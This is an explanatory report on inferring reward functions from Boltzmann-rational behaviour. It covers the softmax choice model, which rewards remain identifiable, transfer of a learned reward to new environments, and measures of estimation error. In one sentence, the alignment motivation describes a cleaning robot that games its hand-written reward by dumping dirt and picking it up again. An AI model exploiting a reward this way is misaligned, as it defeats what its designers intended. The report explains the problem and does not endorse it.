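# Inferring reward functions from Boltzmann-rational agents: what can be identified, how fast estimates converge, and how to measure the error

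## The problem and the Boltzmann model of choice

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent values from what it does. Suppose that over a hundred mornings a woman picks one drink a day from the same counter, choosing tea 67 times, coffee 24 times and juice 9 times. Her tastes stay fixed, and her choice one morning doesn't affect what the counter offers the next. From this tally alone, an observer wants to assign each drink a number that measures how much she values it. She evidently values tea most, but how much more she values it than coffee depends on what the observer assumes about why someone who likes tea best still orders coffee about one morning in four.

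The Boltzmann model supplies such an assumption. Better actions are likelier, by a definite exponential rule, and no action is impossible.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

The numbers the observer wants form a reward function, R. The woman's way of choosing is a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action. Since her choices change nothing, this is the stateless setting. Most decisions do change something, and these are usually described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s,a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy now gives a probability π(a | s) for each action in each state.

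Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total. The central quantity is the action value Q(s,a): the reward of taking a now, plus the expected discounted reward afterwards if the agent goes on optimally. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max over b of Q(s′,b) ]

Here E averages over the next state s′. An optimal agent takes an action with the largest Q in every state.

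In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of finding a reward function from observed behaviour. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises every reward function that would make it so. The paper gives three algorithms, one of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, it uses a heuristic to choose one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies.

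Learning a reward function, rather than copying behaviour, is useful because the reward can still apply when the situation changes. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on apprenticeship learning used the example of highway driving. Traffic is different on each trip, so a recorded trajectory is useless on the next one, but a reward for keeping distance and making progress still applies. The largest published application follows the same logic. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

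Alignment researchers also want to infer rewards because rewards written by hand are easy to get wrong. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Joar Skalse, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues that the problem will persist because reward maximisation is the only way to give an AI system a goal without tying it to what people already know how to do. A system that imitates strong chess players may become slightly better than they are, but finding entirely new strategies requires something like a reward and a search. Skalse adds that inverse reinforcement learning can use ordinary behaviour, which is far more plentiful than the explicit human ratings that other methods need. Its success depends on the behavioural model, the assumed link from reward to action, because people depart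 from every simple model of this kind.

### The Boltzmann policy

Strict optimality cannot explain the drink orders. If tea has the highest reward, an optimal agent orders tea every morning, so a single coffee has probability zero, and so does any record that contains one. The assumption fits the record only if all three drinks have exactly the same reward, and then the difference between 67 and 9 would be due to chance. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy, meaning that the model rules out data that everybody observes.

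The Boltzmann policy removes the zeros. It picks action a with probability

π_β(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions and β ≥ 0 is the rationality parameter. Machine-learning researchers also call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. Suppose tea, coffee and juice have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent, which is roughly the woman's tally.

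With β = 0 the rewards have no effect, and each drink has probability one third. With β = 5 tea has probability 0.993. As β goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the best action, or splits evenly among the best actions if several tie. Some papers call 1/β the temperature, a term from physics.

For inference the useful form is a ratio. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum:

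log( π_β(a) / π_β(b) ) = β (R(a) − R(b))

The observer can therefore estimate reward gaps from the tally. The logarithms of 67/24 and 24/9 are 1.03 and 0.98, while the true gaps are both 1. The formula depends only on the reward gaps multiplied by β, so the tally would be just as likely if every reward were ten higher, or if β were doubled and every reward halved.

### Where the formula comes from

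Three lines of work arrived at this rule from different premises, and the premises matter because they disagree about what a coffee morning is.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, state it as follows. Let P(a, M) be the probability of choosing a from menu M, and let M′ be a smaller menu, drawn from M, that still contains a. Then

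P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × (total probability that the choice from M falls in M′)

In the drinks example, the model gives tea a probability of 0.731 when only tea and coffee are on offer. When juice is added, the agent picks tea or coffee with probability 0.910, and picks tea with probability 0.731 × 0.910 = 0.665, as the axiom requires. Equivalently, the odds of tea against coffee do not depend on whether juice is on offer. If the axiom holds on every menu and no probability is zero, each action has a positive weight v(a), and the agent picks it with probability v(a) divided by the sum of the weights of the actions on offer. Any positive weight can be written as v(a) = exp(βR(a)), so Luce's rule and the Boltzmann policy are equivalent.

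The axiom only constrains comparisons across menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that for some collections of menus, every possible set of choice frequencies obeys Luce's rule. A single menu is the simplest case, because the frequencies themselves can serve as the weights. The formula's close fit to the hundred mornings is therefore no evidence for the model, since any tally without a zero would have fitted equally well.

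Economists arrived at the Boltzmann model through random utility, which assumes that the woman never errs. Each morning, every drink has its usual reward plus a shock, ε(a), that reflects her mood or the weather. Only she sees the shocks, and she takes the drink with the highest total. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices and Rust's 1987 work on sequences of choices. The Boltzmann formula follows if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many measurements.

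Leaving aside a constant that centres the shocks, the total G(a) = R(a) + ε(a) stays below x with probability exp(−exp(−β(x − R(a)))). Let W(a) = exp(−βG(a)). Then W(a) is an exponential waiting time with rate exp(βR(a)), and the action with the highest total has the shortest wait. When the waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one is shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann probability. The centring constant multiplies every rate by the same factor, so it cancels. At β = 1 the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.28, which is more than the difference in reward between tea and coffee.

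The remaining route needs two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a policy q measures how spread out its choices are:

H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a)

It is zero for an agent who always does the same thing and largest for uniform choice. With natural logarithms, uniform choice among three drinks has entropy log 3 = 1.099, and the woman's policy has entropy 0.832. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one policy is from another:

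KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_a q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose an observer has learned nothing and estimates equal rewards for all three drinks, so that the estimated policy is uniform. The divergence from the estimated policy to the true one is 0.309, while in the opposite order it is 0.266. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) puts the estimated policy first, which heavily penalizes an estimate for giving high probability to actions that are poor under the true reward.

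Both quantities appear in a characterisation of the Boltzmann policy as the solution of an optimisation problem. Write Z for the sum Σ_b exp(βR(b)), so that log π_β(a) = βR(a) − log Z. Substituting this into KL(q ‖ π_β) and rearranging gives, for any policy q,

E_q[R] + H(q)/β = (log Z)/β − KL(q ‖ π_β)/β

The left side is expected reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by 1/β. On the right side, only the KL term depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is the Boltzmann policy. So π_β is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is (1/β) log Z. In the drinks example, always ordering tea scores 2.000, choosing uniformly scores 2.099, and the Boltzmann policy scores 2.408. Uniform choice falls short of the maximum by 0.309, which is the divergence already computed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the same maximiser using a Lagrange multiplier.

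Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced entropy into inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, at first as a way to limit what the observer assumes. Suppose the observer summarises a driver's trips by features, such as miles of highway or number of left turns, and knows the driver's average for each. Many distributions over trips reproduce those averages. Ziebart's principle selects the one with the greatest entropy, which *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as making no further assumptions about the behaviour. The solution is again exponential. When the environment adds no randomness, the probability of a trip is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The last step, explained in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to treat the weights as the parameters of the reward and fit them by maximum likelihood. A later version,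 maximum causal entropy, handles random environments by counting only the randomness in the agent's own actions.

The woman's choice of coffee can be read in three ways. Under random utility, coffee was the best drink for her that morning. If she values entropy, she was mixing on purpose. Under noisy optimality, the most common reading in machine learning, she made a mistake. Rawat and Rust doubt the second reading because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy, though they note that in one-off choices it can represent the effort of acquiring information about the options. Choice data cannot show which reading is correct. Kang proves that Gumbel shocks of scale one and an entropy bonus of weight one produce the same distribution over everything an observer sees, and rescaling the rewards extends the result to any β. The reading still affects how the inferred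 rewards should be used. An assistant that serves tea every morning corrects the woman's mistakes under noisy optimality but overrides her tastes under random utility.

### Two sequential agents under one name

When actions affect what happens later, the formula must use action values instead of rewards. Two kinds of action value are in use. Researchers call both resulting types of agent "Boltzmann-rational" and don't always distinguish them.

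| | Boltzmann policy over optimal action values | Soft-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the next state s′ | max over b of Q(s′,b) | (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′,b)) |
| Recursion | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max over b of Q(s′,b) ] | Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′,b)) ] |
| Probability of a in s | proportional to exp(β Q(s,a)) | proportional to exp(β Q_soft(s,a)) |

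The agent in the left column computes what a perfect agent would get from each action and then chooses noisily among the actions, without accounting for the noise in its own later choices. The recursion on the right is the soft Bellman equation, which applies the one-step result in every state. An agent that maximises discounted reward plus an entropy bonus faces the problem just solved in each state, with Q_soft in place of R. The best score it can achieve there is the log-sum-exp, (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ_soft(s,b)), so the previous step should use this as the value of state s. The random-utility agent obeys the same equation if new Gumbel shocks arrive at every step, independent of earlier ones, because the log-sum-exp is also the expected value of the best option after adding the centred shocks. For γ below 1, each recursion has exactly one solution, and iterating from any starting guess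 multiplies the error by at most γ per pass.

A two-step example shows how much the two agents' choices can differ. A visitor chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a single option worth 1, and the right door leads to three options worth 0.8 each. Let β = 1, with no discounting. The ordinary action values are 1 and 0.8, so the agent in the left column takes the right door 45 percent of the time. The soft value of the right door is 0.8 + log 3 = 1.90, so the soft-optimal agent takes it 71 percent of the time. An observer who watches the soft-optimal agent but assumes the other one will conclude, however much data they collect, that each option on the right is worth 0.9 more than the one on the left, when it is actually worth 0.2 less.

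Valuing a larger menu for its own sake is partly an artefact in the example, where the three options are equally good, but it also has a natural interpretation. Someone whose tastes will shift by tomorrow does better with three things to choose from than with one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer another defence, based on an agent that knows it is fallible. A traveller who might miss a connection may sensibly take the slower direct train, though one who never made mistakes would change trains and arrive sooner. The soft-optimal policy captures some of that caution.

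The two agents behave more alike as β grows, and in the limit of infinite β both are optimal. With |A| actions in each state, the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most (log |A|)/β, and over a long horizon the two action values differ by at most γ(log |A|)/(β(1 − γ)). For three actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.95, that bound is about 21, which is large compared with rewards of order one. However, any part of the difference that is the same for all actions in a state has no effect on choice. At β = 0 the left-hand agent chooses uniformly, and the soft-optimal agent approaches uniform choice provided every state offers the same number of actions. In the stateless setting the future adds the same amount to every action, so the two policies coincide.

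Skalse and Abate use "Boltzmann-rational" for the left column and "maximal causal entropy" for the right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit their Boltzmann agent to Luce and to Ziebart, but they compute its action values with a maximum, using a discount factor of 1 and a single episode of finite length. Their sequential results therefore concern the left column, while Kang's equivalence with random utility holds only for the right. The symbol β denotes the discount factor in Kang and in Rawat and Rust. For the noise scale, which is 1/β in this report's notation, Rawat and Rust write σ, Skalse and Abate write α and treat it as an entropy weight, and Kang fixes the value at 1.

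## Step one: find which rewards the behaviour leaves possible

An observer who could watch an agent without limit would learn its policy exactly and, in a sequential problem, the transition probabilities too. Identifiability concerns which reward functions would still be possible given that knowledge, and whether there would be only one. More data cannot remove any ambiguity that remains, because it does not come from sampling error.

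### One-step choices

With repeated one-step choices, an observer who knows β can use the ratio formula to compute every reward gap, R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log( π(a) / π(b) ). This determines the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. Counting unknowns gives the same result. The three drinks have three rewards, but their probabilities sum to one, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers.

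All of this information comes from the mornings when the woman doesn't order tea. If she were a perfect optimiser and ordered tea every day, we would learn only that tea is at least as good as the other drinks. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would fit her behaviour, but so would 2, 1.99 and −50, or three zeros. If she is a Boltzmann agent, how often she orders coffee shows how far its reward falls below tea's, because under the model she chooses lower-reward drinks less often. This inference depends heavily on the exponential rule, since a different rule linking reward gaps to frequencies would give different gaps for the same counts.

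### Sequential choices

When actions affect later states, the observer can still compute gaps, but they are gaps between action values, and each action value mixes an immediate reward with the worth of what follows. Take the soft-optimal agent, and let V(s) be the soft value of state s, the log-sum-exp of its action values. The agent picks action a with probability exp(β(Q_soft(s,a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms and writing out Q_soft gives

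(1/β) log π(a | s) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The observer knows the left side. Solving for the reward shows that it equals (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V is unknown. In fact any function of the state will do in place of V. Choose a number c(s) for each state and define

R_c(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

We can check that an agent with reward R_c follows π by trying c as its soft value function. The action values are then R_c(s,a) + γE[c(s′)], which equals (1/β) log π(a | s) + c(s). Their log-sum-exp is c(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so c solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so c is the agent's soft value function, and the Boltzmann policy for these action values is π. The rewards that fit the behaviour are therefore exactly the functions R_c, one for each choice of c.

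In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a result of this kind for economists' models of dynamic choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved it for entropy-regularised agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, where rewards for events that never occur also remain undetermined. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers and the policy provides |S| × (|A| − 1), so the |S| values c(s) are missing.

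The added term c(s) − γE[c(s′)] is known as potential shaping, after a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. In the expected discounted total over a whole path, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, leaving only c(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's expected total reward changes by this amount, so the differences between policies stay the same.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all rewards that fit the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. An observer who only wants to compare policies under those conditions can therefore ignore the ambiguity, set c to zero and use (1/β) log π(a | s) as the reward.

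### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

Suppose an agent has two states, A and B, and two actions, staying in its current state and moving to the other. It stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5.

With c = 0, the reward is the logarithm of the policy: −0.22 for staying in A, −1.61 for moving from A, and −0.69 for either action in B. With c(A) = 6 and c(B) = 0, staying in A earns 2.78, moving from A earns 4.39, staying in B earns −0.69, and moving from B earns −3.69. A soft-optimal agent follows the same policy under both rewards, even though they are very different.

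A perfect planner would also act the same way under both rewards, staying in A and moving from B. Under the second reward, leaving A gives a higher immediate reward than staying, but the agent must then either remain in B or receive −3.69 for returning. Staying in A forever is worth 5.55, while leaving and then acting optimally is worth 3.93. Under the first reward, the same two plans are worth −0.45 and −2.07, so staying is better by 1.62 in both cases.

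Suppose the way out of A is blocked, so that both actions in A leave the agent there. The choice in A then no longer affects the future, and only the immediate rewards matter. Under the first reward, staying earns −0.22 and moving earns −1.61, so a soft-optimal agent would stay 80 percent of the time. Under the second, staying earns 2.78 and moving earns 4.39, so the agent would stay 17 percent of the time. Nothing the observer saw in the original environment favours either forecast.

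This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result that potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, because their shaped reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The potential term for the next state therefore adjusts when the transitions change. The shaped reward in the example depends only on the state and action, so it has the old environment's transitions built into it. If it also depended on the state reached, moving in the blocked environment would earn −1.61 + 6 − 3 = 1.39, and staying would still be better at 2.78.

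Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when rewards may depend on the next state, behaviour determines them up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution shifts reward among the possible next states without changing any action's expected reward. Once the transitions change, those expectations change too, so S′-redistribution, rather than potential shaping, causes errors when a learned reward is used under new transitions.

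### The set for softmax over ordinary action values

The derivation is almost the same for the agent that computes what a perfect agent would get from each action and then chooses noisily. The value of a state is now the largest action value, which belongs to the most likely action. Measuring each action against that one gives

R_c(s,a) = (1/β) log( π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s) ) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

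where c is again arbitrary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved the result for this agent, and Skalse and Abate showed that the soft-optimal agent leaves the same ambiguity: two rewards that an observer cannot distinguish under one model are also indistinguishable under the other. For perfectly optimal agents the ambiguity is larger.

The two models leave the same ambiguity but different sets of possible rewards. The sets differ by the term (1/β) log max_b π(b | s), which potential shaping usually cannot absorb. In the two-state example, this term is −0.22 in state A and −0.69 in state B, and no choice of c makes up the difference, so no reward fits the behaviour under both models. The observer therefore has to determine which model the agent follows before using any of the methods below.

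### Choosing one reward by normalisation

The simplest way to get a single reward is to impose a condition that only one member of the set meets. Economists usually pick an action in each state and declare its reward to be zero. They call this the anchor action. Putting R_c(s, anchor) = 0 into the formula for the soft-optimal agent gives

c(s) = −(1/β) log π(anchor | s) + γE[c(s′) | s, anchor]

This linear equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so it determines c and therefore the whole reward. Kang recounts that in Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification.

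*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor condition. The observer chooses weights μ(a | s) and requires the weighted average reward in each state to equal a chosen number g(s). Each choice of μ and g selects exactly one reward. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor condition, and equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a reward by a least-squares criterion.

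Applied to the two-state agent, three common normalisations give these rewards:

| Normalisation | c(A) | c(B) | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0 | −1.86 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Moving is worth 0 | 2.61 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

Kang calls the anchor condition a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is true for behaviour in the observed environment, since every policy that gives each action a positive probability is fitted by some reward satisfying the condition. But the choice of anchor can change predictions in a new environment. In state B, whichever of staying and moving is not the anchor has the higher immediate reward, so if both actions led to the same place, the two choices of anchor would predict opposite preferences.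 Anyone who applies the reward to a new environment is therefore treating the anchor as a factual claim about what the agent values, and needs a reason to believe it.

Sometimes the condition imposed on the reward can be based on evidence instead of convention. The cost of an engine, for example, appears on an invoice. A hospital may have a separate dataset recording how patients with each medical condition fared under the doctors' usual treatment choices. If the measured outcome is the reward the doctors were pursuing, its average for each medical condition gives g(s), with the doctors' policy as the weights.

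### Assuming that rewards depend only on the state

Another approach limits the form of the reward. Suppose that it depends on the state alone. All actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, and any preference among them must come from where they lead:

(1/β) ( log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) ) = γ ( E[c(s′) | s,a] − E[c(s′) | s,b] )

Cao and colleagues show that these equations determine c up to a constant exactly when the actions' effects vary enough. This means that for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where two actions lead to different expected values of that function. If every action had the same effect on the next state, an agent whose reward depends only on the state would choose uniformly, and we could learn nothing about its reward from its behaviour.

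The observed behaviour can contradict this assumption, unlike an anchor, because there are usually more equations than unknowns. In the two-state example, staying in A and moving from B both lead to A, so an agent that cared only about states would do both with the same probability. The observed probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so no state-only reward fits.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2017, is designed to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. Kang finds that it recovers the reward only under strong conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact solution. If transitions are random, recovering the reward again requires actions with sufficiently varied effects.

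A known deadline can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose the reward for each action doesn't change over time and the observer knows what each final state is worth to the agent. The observer can then subtract the value of the final states and use the agent's choices at the last decision to infer the differences in immediate reward between actions. The choices one decision earlier also show how the agent values the states it might reach. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this information determines the reward up to a constant. For the two-state agent starting in A, two decisions are enough.

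### Watching the agent under different conditions

If the observer can watch the same reward at work in two settings, they may need no assumption about its form. The settings can differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. Each policy yields its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown function, c₁ or c₂. Since the reward is the same, the formulas must agree for every state and action:

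c₁(s) − γ₁E₁[c₁(s′)] − c₂(s) + γ₂E₂[c₂(s′)] = (1/β) ( log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s) )

This is a system of |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Its solution is never unique, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues proved that this constant is the only ambiguity if the settings differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned their condition into one that is easy to check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two settings, and let I be the identity matrix. Each action gives a block of rows with I − γ₁T₁(a) on the left and I − γ₂T₂(a) on the right. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix formed by stacking these blocks has rank 2|S| − 1.

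For the two-state agent, the original and blocked environments together give a matrix with the required rank of 3, so watching the agent in both would show which reward it has. Changing the discount factor also works. An agent with γ = 0 considers only immediate rewards, so in A it would stay 80 percent of the time under the first of the two earlier rewards and 17 percent under the second. In general, two known discount factors in one environment suffice exactly when the actions are varied enough to identify a state-only reward.

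Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held in every one. It also held in a 100-cell grid where the agent's moves went astray at random, with the randomness set to 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other.

Identification always fails, however, when the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that the agent cannot influence and that evolves independently of everything else. Adding any amount of reward for sunny days changes none of a farmer's choices, so those choices can't reveal whether the farmer likes sunshine. Watching more farmers in other climates doesn't help. Such variables are common in economics. In a standard model of a firm's investment, where productivity follows its own random path, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but identification needed 799.

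They overcame this by assuming that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, remaining capital and investment, all of which were known. This assumption determined the reward completely, including the constant. It works because it rules out rewards for productivity itself, so the result depends on having chosen the right quantities.

### Unknown and non-exponential discounting

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the discount factor, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. When c = 0, the formula for R_c no longer contains γ, so a soft-optimal agent with the reward (1/β) log π(a | s) follows the policy π at every discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces this negative result to Rust in 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar, and identifies the discount factor by restricting the shape of the payoff function.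 *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies people who give extra weight to the present, and relies on restricting how payoffs may vary.

People may not discount exponentially. Behavioural studies often find that hyperbolic discounting fits better, where a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the agent wants to buy the membership and exercise. Once it has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

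Such an agent can plan in several ways. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each, for environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For the naive and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which can shift the agent's own kind of action value by any amount that depends only on the state. They leave open exactly which rewards are compatible with the resolute agent's behaviour.

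Their main result concerns using the inferred reward with a different discount function. For example, a helper might want to work out what the gym-goer would do if their preferences were consistent. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away, and suppose that d(1)/d(0) differs from the helper's exponential discount factor γ. Then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds in nearly all such environments, because it requires only that some action affects the chance of reaching some non-terminal state.

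The result covers not only hyperbolic discounting but also an exponential discounter whose factor differs from the one used for planning, which is why the two-state agent's possible rewards led to different behaviour at γ = 0. The human case is harder because a hyperbolic discounter's weights match no single exponential factor, so anyone planning consistently on that person's behalf cannot avoid the mismatch.

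### Carrying the reward to a new environment

A reward does not have to be fully identified to transfer to a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward inferred from two environments is safe to use in a third if and only if watching an agent in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. They tested this on a grid with random wind, which prevents identification because the agent cannot influence it. After four agents had been observed under different wind distributions, observing more did not narrow the set, and the inferred reward produced the right policy under a new distribution.

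*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) reports a stricter standard for a reward that must work under arbitrary changes: the observer must know it up to a constant. The paper also shows that the rank condition is not a reliable guarantee when the observer has only finite data.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns 1 whenever it is in state 1. In the first environment, its actions don't affect where it goes. In the second, they have an effect of size δ in one state only. For any δ above zero the rank condition holds, so an observer who knew both policies exactly could recover the reward. But when δ is small, the agent chooses almost uniformly in both environments, and so would an agent with the opposite reward, which loses 1 whenever it is in state 1. Telling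 the two apart then takes an enormous amount of data. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1 once it gets there. At β = 1, an agent with the true reward leaves state 1 about 34 percent of the time, and one with the reversed reward leaves about 64 percent of the time.

The rank shows only whether the two environments differ, but an estimate also depends on how much they differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles, which measure how far apart two linear spaces are, to compare the spaces of shaping terms that each environment leaves undetermined. Constants belong to both spaces, so the smallest angle is always zero. The rank condition requires the second-smallest angle to be nonzero. If that angle is large enough, a reward that nearly explains both agents' behaviour will transfer to any transition probabilities with a small loss. With only one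 agent, they can guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original.

In practice, it helps to choose the environments carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environment for each demonstration. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose policy is most sensitive to the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The guarantee assumes that the observer knows β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An error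 remains in any other environment whose policy depends on parts of the reward that the available environments don't reveal.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Often there is no second environment and no trustworthy anchor, but someone still has to choose a policy for a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three responses. Many methods pick any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. A planner can instead minimise the largest possible loss over all the rewards that fit, but this may be too conservative and is usually hard to compute. The third option is to minimise the average loss over those rewards. This is easy because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so the best policy on average is the best policy for the average reward.

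The average depends on how the planner weights the possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that spreading the weight evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any behaviour. They instead bound the values of states and the gaps between action values, which gives equal weight to all policies whose action probabilities exceed some chosen minimum. The average, or centroid, is then proportional to log π(a | s) for a soft-optimal agent and to log(π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s)) for softmax over ordinary action values.

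These are the two formulas derived earlier with c = 0, because the bounds on c(s) are symmetric about zero and its average is therefore zero. For the two-state agent, the centroid is the first of the two rewards, and staying is optimal under this reward when the way out of A is blocked.

Planning with the centroid in effect makes the agent repeat its old actions. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, this happened even though the arrow actions had opposite effects in the original and new grids. Repeating the actions makes sense if the agent valued them for themselves, but if it pressed the right arrow to reach something on the right, the same action now moves it away from that thing.

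## Step two: choose how to measure the error

The observer's estimate R, made from a finite record of behaviour, differs from the true reward R*, and how much the difference matters depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose β = 1 and the true rewards for tea, coffee and juice are 2, 1 and 0, but the estimate is 4, 2 and 0. An assistant that serves the highest-rated drink will make no mistakes. A café owner who uses the estimate to forecast sales will expect the woman to order tea on 87 percent of mornings, instead of the correct 67 percent.

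### Three measures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work with three kinds of error. Let p and p* be the Boltzmann policies for R and R*, and let a_R be the action that R ranks highest. In the stateless setting, the errors in a single round are:

best-response regret = max_a R*(a) − R*(a_R)

KL error = KL(p ‖ p*)

sup-norm error = max_a |R(a) − R*(a)|

The sup-norm error only makes sense after normalisation, so here both sets of rewards must have the same sum.

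An observer who revises the estimate after every choice produces a sequence of estimates R_1, …, R_T. The cumulative error is the sum of their errors. If that sum grows more slowly than T, the average error per round goes to zero.

Four estimates for the drinks example show how far the measures can disagree:

| Estimate for tea, coffee, juice | Best-response regret | KL error | Sup-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|
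| 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 1.49, 1.51, 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 2, 1, −50 | 0 | 0.09 | 33.3 |

Only the third estimate would make an assistant serve the wrong drink, yet it has the smallest sup-norm error and the second-smallest KL error.

Best-response regret is the right measure for an assistant that will choose once from the same menu on the woman's behalf, because it depends only on which action the learned reward ranks highest. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what can go wrong when the available options change. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A and appears to have learned the right reward, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

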